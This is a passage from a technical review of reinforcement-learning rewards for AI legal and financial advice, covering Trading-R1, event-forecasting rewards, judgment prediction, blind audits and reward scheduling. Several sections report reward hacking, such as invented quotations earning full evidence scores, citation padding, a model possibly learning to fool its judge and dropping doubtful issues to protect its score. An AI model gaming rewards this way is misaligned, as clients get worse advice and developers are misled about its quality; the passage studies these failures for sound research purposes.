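The near-perfect consistency score of 0.974 is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the model was trained to raise that score. On US shares, which it was not trained on, its consistency was almost the same as the untrained model's and its hallucination rate was slightly higher. Its US return of 15.3% was also below the untrained model's 16.9%. It beat the returns-only model there by 2.7 points, but its own results had a standard deviation of 4.3 points between runs. The repair therefore prevented most of the damage from training on returns, but did not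 make the model clearly better than it was before training.

A consistent answer can also ignore what the client asked for. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the prompt specifies distressed companies with new managers and falling debts. The answer includes several statements that none of these things appear in the news, but it still recommends five companies with good sales or earnings news, using figures from the news.

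The researchers stopped training at a fixed step and say that longer training might teach the model to fool the judge.

### Trading-R1: rewards for format, quotations and decisions

An earlier model combined returns with rewards for the written analysis. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained Qwen3-4B on data about 12 large US companies and two index funds from January 2024 to May 2025. The model wrote an analysis and chose one of five ratings from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The correct rating came from price changes over 3, 7 and 15 days, adjusted for volatility. The reward had three parts:

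- *Structure* rewarded five to seven sections with headings, bullet points, bold text and tables.
- *Evidence* rewarded bullet points that contained an opinion, a quotation and a source.
- *Decision* gave 1 for the correct rating, 0.75 for the right direction at the wrong strength, and penalties of up to 2.25 for other errors.

The evidence reward was meant to reduce hallucination, but the published formula only detects the formatting of a quotation and a source. It does not compare the quotation with the input, so an invented quotation in italics can receive the maximum score.

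The decision reward, as printed, also has two problems. The researchers say the ratings depend on future returns, but the algorithm compares each day's price with earlier prices. A model trained on those ratings would learn to describe a recent trend instead of predicting the next one. The researchers also say they penalise false optimism most heavily, but in the printed table the largest penalty is for predicting "strong sell" when "strong buy" was correct. The code they ran may differ from what they printed.

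In a simulation covering June to August 2024, the finished model returned an average of 5.0% on five companies and one index fund, compared with 3.2% for GPT-4.1. Versions trained only by imitation or only by reinforcement learning averaged 1.8% and 1.5%. The researchers excluded those three months from training but used data from the following nine, so the model could have learned which companies later did well. Qwen3 came out eight months after the test period ended, so its original training data may also have included this information. The test was also very short. On Apple, the model's ratio of return to volatility was 1.80. Over a quarter of a year, this gives *t* = 1.80 × √0.25 = 0.9, which is not statistically significant.

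Xiao and colleagues recommend the model for research support but advise against using it for high-stakes decisions. They note that a strong company can be a poor short-term trade, and that traders with different risk tolerances can profit from opposite positions.

### Newer training on US shares

Guo and colleagues dealt with leakage more carefully. Their training data ended in December 2023, and their test began in May 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 models they trained. A forecast scored zero if it got the direction wrong, and otherwise up to 100 depending on how closely it matched the size of the movement. Training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 24.0 to 47.0 and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 27.4 to 54.7.

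For these scores, the researchers kept only questions where the evidence available at the time supported what the share later did, and nobody giving advice can know in advance which questions those are. On all 412 candidate questions from the last period, the larger model scored 35.17, the momentum rule 28.33 and the smaller model 25.91. Most of the improvement came from predicting larger movements, since the untrained models had predicted movements that were far too small.

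The results give little support to the claim that GRPO suits noisy markets. After the smaller model had learned from example investigations, GRPO raised its score only from 40.7 to 41.4, while a method that estimated the expected reward separately at each step raised it to 47.0. The difference may be due more to the length of the investigations than to market noise.

### Rewarding forecasts of events

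Other researchers reward a model for predicting whether an event will happen. The model states a probability and loses points equal to its *Brier score*, the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Like the confidence reward that Che and colleagues recommend, this penalty favours accurate probabilities.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, and its stated probabilities became much more reliable. In a simulation, its bets returned more than 10%. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search for evidence during training, filtering out anything published after each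 question's cutoff. Its probabilities became 30% to 40% better calibrated, while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. The researchers regard this as more disciplined research.

Event forecasts can provide many more independent results than market returns can. Suppose events of one kind happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who always says 70% has an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 50% has a score of 0.25. About 84 independent questions are enough to distinguish the two forecasters at *t* = 2, and Afifi and colleagues had more than 2,100 questions. Related questions, such as several about one election, would each add less information.

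A single result is still a poor measure of the reasoning behind a forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, and considers rewarding the research process as well. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that such rewards can encourage reasoning that merely justifies the outcome, and that the model may already have read about past events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that long training can push the model's probabilities towards 0% or 100%. *AlphaBet* (2026) has the model forecast the same event on several dates, so the reward also depends on how it responds to new information.

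Better forecasts could still improve one part of financial advice. The woman considering a Roth conversion needs an estimate of her later tax rate, and a developer could train a model on questions such as whether Congress will raise the 22% rate by a certain date. But her rate also depends on how much she withdraws each year, and rewarding only the forecasts wouldn't train the model to ask her about that.

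## Rewarding advice by case outcomes

A developer can use court decisions to reward a model in two ways. One is *legal judgment prediction*, in which the model predicts a decision and a program compares the prediction with the real judgment. The other is to reward the model when a client who followed its advice did well.

Courts publish many judgments, so data for predicting case outcomes are plentiful. Lee, On and colleagues (2025) collected 24,406 Korean judgments for *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, and Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on more than 239,000 Chinese criminal cases for *JPO*.

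Clients' results are much harder to obtain, because hardly anyone records what advice a client received, whether she followed it and how things turned out for her. GRPO also needs a reward for every answer in a group. If a model writes four answers to one client, she can follow only one, and nobody learns what would have happened had she followed one of the others.

### A sound settlement that looks like a mistake

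Suppose a claimant in a contract dispute has a 30% chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost him $20,000 whether he wins or loses. Going to trial is worth 0.3 × 100,000 − 20,000 = $10,000 on average. The other side offers $40,000, and a model advises him to accept.

A year later, a court awards $100,000 to another claimant with almost the same facts, who keeps $80,000 after costs. A reward based on that result would treat the advice to settle as a $40,000 mistake. But with a 30% chance of winning, about seven in ten such claimants will lose $20,000 each, which leaves them $60,000 worse off than if they had settled. On average, settling is better by 0.7 × 60,000 − 0.3 × 40,000 = $30,000.

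The advice would be wrong only if the chance of winning, *p*, were above 60%, because only then would 100,000*p* − 20,000 exceed 40,000. One judgment can't show whether that chance was 30% or 70%, or whether the client could have afforded to lose. A client who couldn't afford to lose might have had reason enough to settle.

### Which disputes reach a judgment

About two-thirds of cases in the United States settle, while the rate elsewhere is often 20% or lower, according to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025). Settled cases leave no judgment to train on, and they tend to differ from those that courts decide.

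George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out an influential explanation in 1984. In their model, each dispute has a position on a scale, such as how careless the defendant was, and the law draws a line on that scale. Both sides know where the line is, but each estimates the position of the dispute with some error. Let *P*ₚ be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and *P*_d the defendant's estimate of the same chance. If the award would be *J*, and the two sides' total costs are *C* for a trial and *S* for a settlement, they go to trial when

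*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*.

Otherwise some payment would leave both better off than a trial, and the model assumes that they agree on one. In the contract example, if the defendant agrees that he has a 30% chance of losing and would also spend $20,000 on a trial, he gains by paying anything below $50,000, and the claimant gains by accepting anything above $10,000.

Close cases are more likely to go to trial because small disagreements about the facts matter more in them. Klerman and Lee give an example in which the two sides' estimates of the facts differ by one standard deviation. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the line between winning and losing, the plaintiff puts the chance of a plaintiff win at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. If both think the case strongly favors the defendant, the figures are about 2.2% and 0.1%. If a trial costs $30,000 more than a settlement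 and the award would be $100,000, the case goes to trial when the two sides' figures differ by more than 30 percentage points, which happens only in the close case.

Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of tried cases if both sides had equal stakes and estimated their chances very accurately. This prediction has only modest support. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1995) found win rates close to 50% where few cases went to trial, but often far from 50% where many did. In *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes* (Siegelman and Waldfogel, 1999), the full model fitted four of six types of case. Chang tested the model on about half a million Taiwanese observations and found "strongly suggestive evidence" for it.

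The evidence that tried cases are unusual is stronger. Klerman and Lee describe a study by Studdert and Mello in which experts reviewed files on medical malpractice claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. If half of all claims involved an error, the share of tried claims that did would be 0.5 × 10 / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 23), or about 30%. A model trained on those trials would underestimate the strength of a new claim.

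A developer cannot correct for this with one standard adjustment, because the direction of selection varies. In thirteenth-century English criminal prosecutions, juries found 82% of defendants guilty in litigated cases but 37% in cases where the parties had tried to settle. A study of New York cases found little or no selection. Judgments still contain useful information, and Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's further claim that nothing about the law or the judges can be inferred from win rates.

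### How many cases it takes

Even among tried cases, the result depends on more than the advice. Judges may disagree about whether a manager's remarks gave notice of dismissal, and a lawyer's skill or a witness's testimony can outweigh the strength of the case. Appeals can also change the result years later. In *Ricks*, the trial court dismissed the professor's claim as too late, the appeal court revived it, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in December 1980, more than three years after he sued. If the advice "you are too late" had been scored by the latest ruling, its score would have changed twice.

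Averaging over many cases reduces this noise, as it does for market returns, but it takes a lot of them. Suppose clients who follow one model's advice win 60% of their cases, and clients who follow another's win 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a developer needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 cases per group.

If two-thirds of disputes settle, each group needs at least 4,590 disputes to yield 1,530 decided cases. Detecting a difference between 60% and 58% would take about 9,500 decided cases per group. These figures assume that the groups have equally strong cases and equally good lawyers, which would require assigning clients to models at random. A higher win rate does not necessarily mean better advice, because a model can raise it by telling everyone with a doubtful claim to settle.

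### The right decision for the wrong reason

Judgment prediction doesn't require following clients, since a developer can score every answer in a group against the same judgment. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* that a correct prediction may rest on bad reasoning.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a man in Hunan, China, who obtained 50,000 yuan by fraud. Local rules class that amount as "huge", which carries three to ten years in prison. He confessed, repaid the victim and received three years. A model could predict the same sentence by wrongly classing the amount as "large", which carries up to three years, ignoring the confession and imposing the maximum. It would still earn the full outcome reward. Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward, scored by a language model, for identifying the factors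 that affect the sentence.

Lee and colleagues tested directly whether rewarding the reasoning helps. Their dataset, LEGIT, has 24,106 training cases and 300 test cases, all civil and administrative cases from Korean district courts. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues, and each issue includes a party's argument and the court's conclusion. For example, an insurance claim after a death might depend on whether the death was an accident, which in turn depends on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external.

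An answer can earn 10 points:

- 5 points for the correct *final order*, meaning what the court decided on the main claim;
- up to 2 points for the share of the other issues that it mentions;
- up to 3 points for the share of those issues that it both mentions and decides as the court did.

The researchers used GRPO to train two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. One version earned 10 points for the correct final order and nothing otherwise, while the other earned the full LEGIT score. Both lost points for garbled or repetitive text. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, judged the answers for both rewards, and Gemini-2.0-Flash graded the test answers.

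The average LEGIT score was 4.02 before training, 4.31 after training on the final order alone, and 4.77 after training on the full score. The full score's advantage is partly due to the test using the same scoring system as that reward. But the model trained only on final orders was also worse at predicting them than the model trained on the full score.

One likely reason is that the final order gives GRPO no training signal when all eight answers in a group get it right or all get it wrong, even if some reason much better than others. Scores for the issues distinguish those answers. But the researchers trained each version only once, and on 300 cases an accuracy of around 40% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. Half of the full reward came from the final order, so the experiment does not show what rewarding the reasoning alone would do.

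After training with the full reward, the model decided more issues correctly but mentioned fewer of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid subtle issues, because a mistake on one tends to make the conclusions that depend on it wrong. The scoring makes this plausible. If a case has six issues besides the main claim, mentioning one earns 0.33 points even if the model decides it wrongly. If raising that issue makes the correct final order 7 percentage points less likely, the model loses 0.35 points on average. A client would often prefer to hear about the doubtful issue, since her lawyer could investigate it. Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents raised all three parts of the score, including the number of issues it mentioned.

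The grading is reasonably reliable but lenient. Two groups of lawyers agreed closely when they applied the LEGIT criteria to 44 answers, but language models accepted arguments that merely resembled the one in the judgment more often than the lawyers did. The score also ignores citations. The researchers found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers for a single legal rule, but each judgment cited only one or two of them, so matching an answer's citations against the judgment would reject many good citations.

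### Other rewards for the reasoning

Researchers have tried several ways to reward more than the decision. *Legal∆*, by Dai and colleagues, uses the model's own confidence, measuring how much the model's score for its answer rises when it reasons first instead of answering directly. The reward for correctness is multiplied by σ(0.2 × *d*), where *d* is the rise and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 0.73 of the reward if the reasoning raises the score by 5, and 0.27 if it lowers the score by 5. A wrong answer earns nothing for its reasoning, even if the reasoning is careful.

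This addition helped most with predicting prison sentences, where it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 56.2% to 67.1%. Accuracy in calculating sums of money fell slightly, from 79.8% to 79.4%. The researchers also measured the model's confidence, the prominence it gave to legal terms, and how strongly its reasoning led another model to the correct answer. No lawyers graded the reasoning, and none of these measures shows that it is legally sound, since a persuasive but mistaken argument can also increase confidence.

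Kang and colleagues rewarded consistency between steps. Their program estimates whether the facts fit the cited articles of law, whether the articles fit the charge, and whether the sentence is typical for the charge. The last check can penalise a correct answer. If most people convicted of an offence receive two years but the facts of one case justify six months, a two-year sentence still scores higher for consistency. Three legal experts rated the reasoning on 800 test cases without knowing the automatic scores. Their ratings correlated with those scores at 0.64 to 0.72, so the scores reflect expert opinion but leave much of its variation unexplained.

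*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model's searches for legal sources. In one example, a man borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A search for "elements of the crime of fraud" misses the question of whether the victim meant to give up the phone, which separates fraud from theft. An outcome reward cannot show which of several searches went wrong, so the researchers compared successful and failed attempts at the same case to write criteria for good searches, and updated the criteria as the model improved. Three language models rated the trained model's searches as more specific and more open to competing charges than those of the other systems.

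The table compares training with and without each addition. The figures for Kang and colleagues come from a 3-billion-parameter model and show the effect of the consistency reward alone.

| Study | Added reward | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Issues mentioned and decided correctly | LEGIT score, out of 10 | 4.31 | 4.77 |
| Dai and colleagues | Confidence gained from reasoning | Average on five legal tasks, out of 100 | 70.48 | 73.45 |
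| Kang and colleagues | Consistency between steps | Closeness of predicted sentence, out of 1 | 0.481 | 0.536 |
| Yang and colleagues | Quality of searches | Average of 12 prediction scores, out of 100 | 59.9 | 61.5 |

In all four studies, rewarding part of the reasoning improved the predictions. The gains were modest, and prison sentences remain hard to predict; the model trained by Yang and colleagues got only 22% to 26% of them right. Reinforcement learning can also fail to help. In *ReGal*, Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model on Indian judgments with feedback from another model, and the trained model did worse than supervised and commercial models.

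A step-by-step reward can still depend partly on the case outcome. *LegalReasoner* (2025) trains a program to score each step of an answer, partly by sampling judgments from that point and checking them against the real one. A mistaken step that usually leads to the right judgment would score well on that part.

### From a prediction to advice

Predicting a judgment is easier than advising a client before the court has ruled. Lee and colleagues took the facts from the whole judgment, written after the court had heard the evidence and decided what mattered. The Illinois woman has only her memory of the meeting, and her manager may remember it differently. To help her, a model has to ask what else she can prove, and it doesn't practice asking when it is rewarded for predicting judgments from settled facts.

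Advice about settling also requires a probability and an amount, but LEGIT rewards a single predicted order. It excludes judgments that mention compensation for damages because judges have discretion over the sum. This makes the reward more reliable but removes many of the cases where a claimant most needs to know what the claim is worth.

A developer could instead reward accurate probabilities, using the Brier score, but the probabilities would describe only the kinds of cases that courts decide. Suppose a claimant has a 50% chance of winning $100,000 and a trial would cost him $20,000, so going to trial is worth $30,000 on average. If a model trained on an unrepresentative set of trials estimates his chance at 30%, a trial will seem to be worth only $10,000. He will then accept a settlement offer of $20,000 and give up $10,000 on average.

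## Detecting and limiting damage to the unchecked advice

Rewards from citation databases, markets and courts all leave part of the advice unmeasured, so developers need a separate way to find out whether that part is getting worse. The most direct way is to have lawyers or financial advisers grade answers written before and after training.

### A blind audit

The audit takes five steps:

1. Before training, the developer sets aside a fixed set of prompts and never trains on them.
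2. Experts write down what an acceptable answer to each prompt must contain. For the Illinois woman, it must ask what her manager said or explain that the deadline may run from the meeting.
3. The starting model and the trained model answer every prompt with the same search tool, number of searches and length limit.
4. A program removes the models' names, masks the case names and shuffles the answers.
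5. Lawyers or advisers mark the unchecked part of each answer as acceptable or unacceptable.

The list in step 2 lets graders catch omissions. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) notes that common factuality tests score what a model says but don't check whether it left out anything a full answer should contain.

Hu and colleagues graded part of their legal model's work in a similar way. Three annotators with legal training compared 500 pairs of reasoning traces in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. At least two of the three agreed on 96% of the pairs. Gemini 3 Pro, used as an automatic judge, matched the annotators' combined verdict on 84%. A developer could therefore use a model to grade most answers and have lawyers grade a sample. But Gemini had supplied two of the training rewards, so the trained model may have learned to write text that Gemini scores highly.

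The developer can also track some simple counts at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training):

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Citations per answer | The count rises but the advice does not improve |
| Mentions per distinct authority | The model repeats the same citations |
| Answer length | Many answers end at the length limit |
| Share of questions answered | The model refuses more often or leaves out its conclusion |
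| Distinct authorities across all answers | A few famous cases replace a wider range |

Damage can appear early in training. When Sahoo and Shenk rewarded citations, legal terms and length, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45 of a 476-step run. They had also designed a score to detect answers that only looked lawyerly. It depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also encouraged, so after training nearly every answer, right or wrong, scored close to the maximum. Counting such features can show a developer how a model earns its reward, but judging the advice still requires independent grades.

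### How many answers to grade

Suppose 80% of the starting model's answers are acceptable, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75% at the 5% significance level. An unpaired test needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 graded answers per model.

At 15 minutes per answer, grading the 2,180 answers would take 545 hours. A smaller audit of 300 answers per model would have only about a 31% chance of detecting the same fall.

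A paired test gives both models the same prompts and counts only those where the grades differ. Suppose 10% of prompts change from acceptable to unacceptable after training and 5% change the other way. The net fall is still 5 points, but the developer needs only about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 + 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 470 prompts,

or 940 graded answers. Pairing helps because the two models usually get the same grade on the same prompt. If their grades were unrelated, about 35% of prompts would differ and pairing would save nothing. Large damage is easier to detect. In Sahoo and Shenk's paired test of 320 questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only four.

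The developer should decide in advance how large a fall in the quality of the unchecked advice is tolerable. Liu, Cui and colleagues did this in *HERALD* (2026) when they strengthened the penalty on search agents for citing passages the agents had not retrieved. The new penalty would pass only if the confidence interval for the change in answer accuracy lay entirely above −2 points. With 256 questions in each of three test sets, it passed on two and failed on the third. An audit that is too small tends to fail under this rule, whereas under an ordinary significance test it tends to find no damage.

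### Faults that look like gains or losses

Even a large audit can mislead if it compares the models unfairly. In their position paper on training with checkable rewards, Tu and colleagues describe several unfair comparisons, mostly in tests of mathematics and factual questions.

Unequal test conditions can create an apparent gain or loss. One model had a published score of 46.7% on a set of competition problems, but it scored 30.9% when Tu and colleagues averaged 32 single attempts per problem under standard settings. Sahoo and Shenk's limit of 256 tokens may have created an apparent loss, but they did not repeat the test with a higher limit.

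A model can also score higher because it answers more questions. On one factual test, an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a model of the same size trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.1%). An audit of legal advice should therefore report how often each model declines to answer, and compare quality on the questions both answered. Otherwise a model could seem to have improved when it had only stopped saying when it was uncertain.

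A model may also have memorised the test questions. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem in an older test set, it answered 58% of them correctly. It answered none correctly on a newer set. Published judgments may also be in a model's training data, so the audit needs newly written facts.

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for such comparisons. It requires equal test budgets, at least three random seeds, a measure of how reliable the model's stated confidence is, and at least one test set that shows no sign of memorisation. If a language model grades the answers, it should score them under several differently worded instructions to show how much the wording affects the result. A developer testing a citation reward should also repeat the training itself.

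### Rewarding one check at a time

Developers can reduce damage by changing the reward, for example by counting each authority once, adding a reward for answer quality, or scaling market returns by consistency. Hu and colleagues instead changed when each reward applies.

The primary rewards stay on throughout training, while a scheduling program turns on one *auxiliary reward* at a time, such as the reward for authentic statutes. Every 100 steps, the program scores the model on a *development set*, a separate set of cases used to make decisions during training. If the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four evaluations, the program turns off the auxiliary reward and restores the best checkpoint from the period when that reward was on. It then turns on the next auxiliary reward, or continues with the primary rewards alone if none remain.

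The researchers compared this method with leaving the authenticity reward on throughout, using that reward as the only auxiliary one:

| Measure | Before GRPO | Reward always on | Reward scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity score | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Law score | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Statute citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

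Scheduling prevented most of the padding. It also seems to have reduced false citations, from roughly 1.46 per response to 1.02. If the model had kept all its false citations and only added genuine ones, its authenticity score would have risen to about 0.66 instead of 0.761.

The improvement in the Law score is small, but results from the full method add some support. With all six auxiliary rewards scheduled in turn, the average benchmark score was 0.7786, compared with 0.7684 for the primary rewards alone. Retiring rewards without restoring the best checkpoint gave 0.7718. In a separate experiment, changing the order of the rewards produced scores with a standard deviation of 0.0027, so the full method's gain over the primary rewards is probably larger than chance variation.

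Restoring checkpoints means repeating some of the training. In the worst case, the researchers' settings require 1.8 times as many training steps as ordinary GRPO, and 55 evaluations on the development set.

The method's main limitation is that it needs a development score the developer can trust, because that score alone determines when to retire a reward. Hu and colleagues could compare many of their model's conclusions with real judgments, but there is no such reference answer for whether the Illinois woman's manager gave notice. If lawyers graded 1,090 answers at each of the 55 evaluations, they would grade almost 60,000 answers and still could not detect a change as small as 0.0005. A cheaper score might fail to measure the same qualities that the citation reward omits, and scheduling would not protect those qualities.

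### Limiting credit to the relevant words

Scheduling still gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Token-level methods instead apply the penalty mainly to the words at fault.

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on financial questions that a model had to answer from supplied documents. On average, only 2.77% of the tokens in the starting model's answers were false or unsupported. During training, a language model finds the factual claims in each answer and checks them against the documents. If the claim that revenue fell by 11.4% is wrong, only the tokens of "11.4%" get an advantage of −1. Tokens in correct claims split a positive advantage equal in size to the total penalty, and all other tokens get zero. With four wrong tokens and 80 correct ones, each correct token gets +0.05.

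The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters. *Faithfulness* is the share of answers with no unsupported claims, and *informativeness* measures how much useful information remains compared with the untrained model's answers. Before training, faithfulness was 34.6%.

| Training method | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one score per answer | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |
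| BALTO with penalties only | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| BALTO penalising the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% |
| BALTO missing 20% of wrong tokens | 87.5% | 55.7% |
| BALTO marking 20% of correct tokens as wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% |

BALTO preserved more information than ordinary GRPO but still lost a lot. Its advantage was less clear for a model with 4 billion parameters. Faithfulness was 88.7% with BALTO and 78.2% with GRPO, but BALTO's answers were slightly less informative, and a separate model judge rated the GRPO answers better in 57.7% of comparisons.

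In the last two rows, marking correct words as wrong did much more harm than missing errors. A legal citation lookup makes the same kind of mistake when it rejects a genuine case that its database doesn't cover. A developer using this method should therefore leave failed lookups unscored until another source confirms that the case doesn't exist.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to locate the words relevant to each check. The model processes its answer with and without the information behind a check, and the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get more of that check's advantage. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's database queries averaged 73.15% accuracy, compared with 71.55% when each reward was spread evenly. Every token still gets some share, so the method reduces the effect on other text but does not remove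 it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a stricter version, which excludes the words stating the model's confidence from the factuality reward so that training on facts does not affect them.

Nobody appears to have tested token-level credit on legal citations. Token-level credit would keep the penalty for an invented case from also applying to the question about the manager, but it would not stop the model from choosing landmark cases over closer precedents. The reasoning that follows a citation depends on the cited case, so changing which cases the model cites would still change the advice.

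### Keeping the model near its starting point

A penalty for drifting from the starting model might limit damage that nobody has identified. Sahoo and Shenk used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02, but it did not prevent the early fall in accuracy. At step 45 the measured divergence was about 0.007, so the penalty was about 0.00015, while the average reward had risen by 0.26 since step 15. A serious change can produce a small average divergence, because leaving out a line such as "Answer: Yes" affects only a few tokens.

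A heavier penalty would restrain useful changes as well as harmful ones. In the earlier example with careless, careful and landmark answers, the weight of the penalty would determine whether training stops near the peak in quality or goes past it. The developer needs grades of the advice to choose that weight well. If answers with better citations tend to give worse advice from the start of training, even a small change that raises the reward does harm.

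Sahoo and Shenk suggest more specific repairs, such as putting the conclusion first and capping the reward for length below what the token limit allows, but have not tested them.

### Checking after the answer is written

A developer can also leave citations out of the reward and check them only after the model has written its answer. The check then has no effect on how the model reasons. For each citation that fails, a program can do one of three things:

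- It can warn the reader that it could not confirm the case.
- It can ask the model to find a real authority for the sentence, or remove the claim if there is none.
- It can block the whole answer.

When the database has gaps, blocking also stops many answers whose citations are all genuine. With repair, the model may attach a real case that does not support the claim. Someone has to read the new case to check, and automatic readers are still unreliable. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested on legal briefs had an F1 score of only 68.8%.

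Some developers have the model write several answers and show the user one that passes the check. This brings back some of the pressure to favor passing answers that developers meant to avoid by leaving the check out of training. In the earlier example of the Illinois woman's question, the four answers had an average quality of 0.65, but the two that passed averaged only 0.5. If a program draws four times at random from that set, with replacement, and returns a passing answer if there is one, it finds one 94% of the time. Average quality then falls to 0.52, almost as low as training on the same check would push it.

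Filtering only chooses among answers the model already writes, so it doesn't teach the model new habits such as repeating *Ricks*. If the developer later trains the model on the answers that passed, the model could learn such habits.

When a score is flawed, choosing from more candidates also makes a bad answer more likely to pass. Liu, Cui and colleagues replaced citations in search agents' answers with real passages that the agents had never retrieved, then rescored the answers. With a single replacement, 4.38% of the altered answers scored at least as high as the originals. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring of 16 replacements, the share rose to 13.74%. They created these errors deliberately, so the figures do not measure how often filtering fails in ordinary use.

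Repairing a single answer avoids most of this pressure, because the check runs after the model has written its analysis. If the answer to the Illinois woman includes a question about what her manager said but cites an invented case, the program can replace or remove the citation and keep the question.
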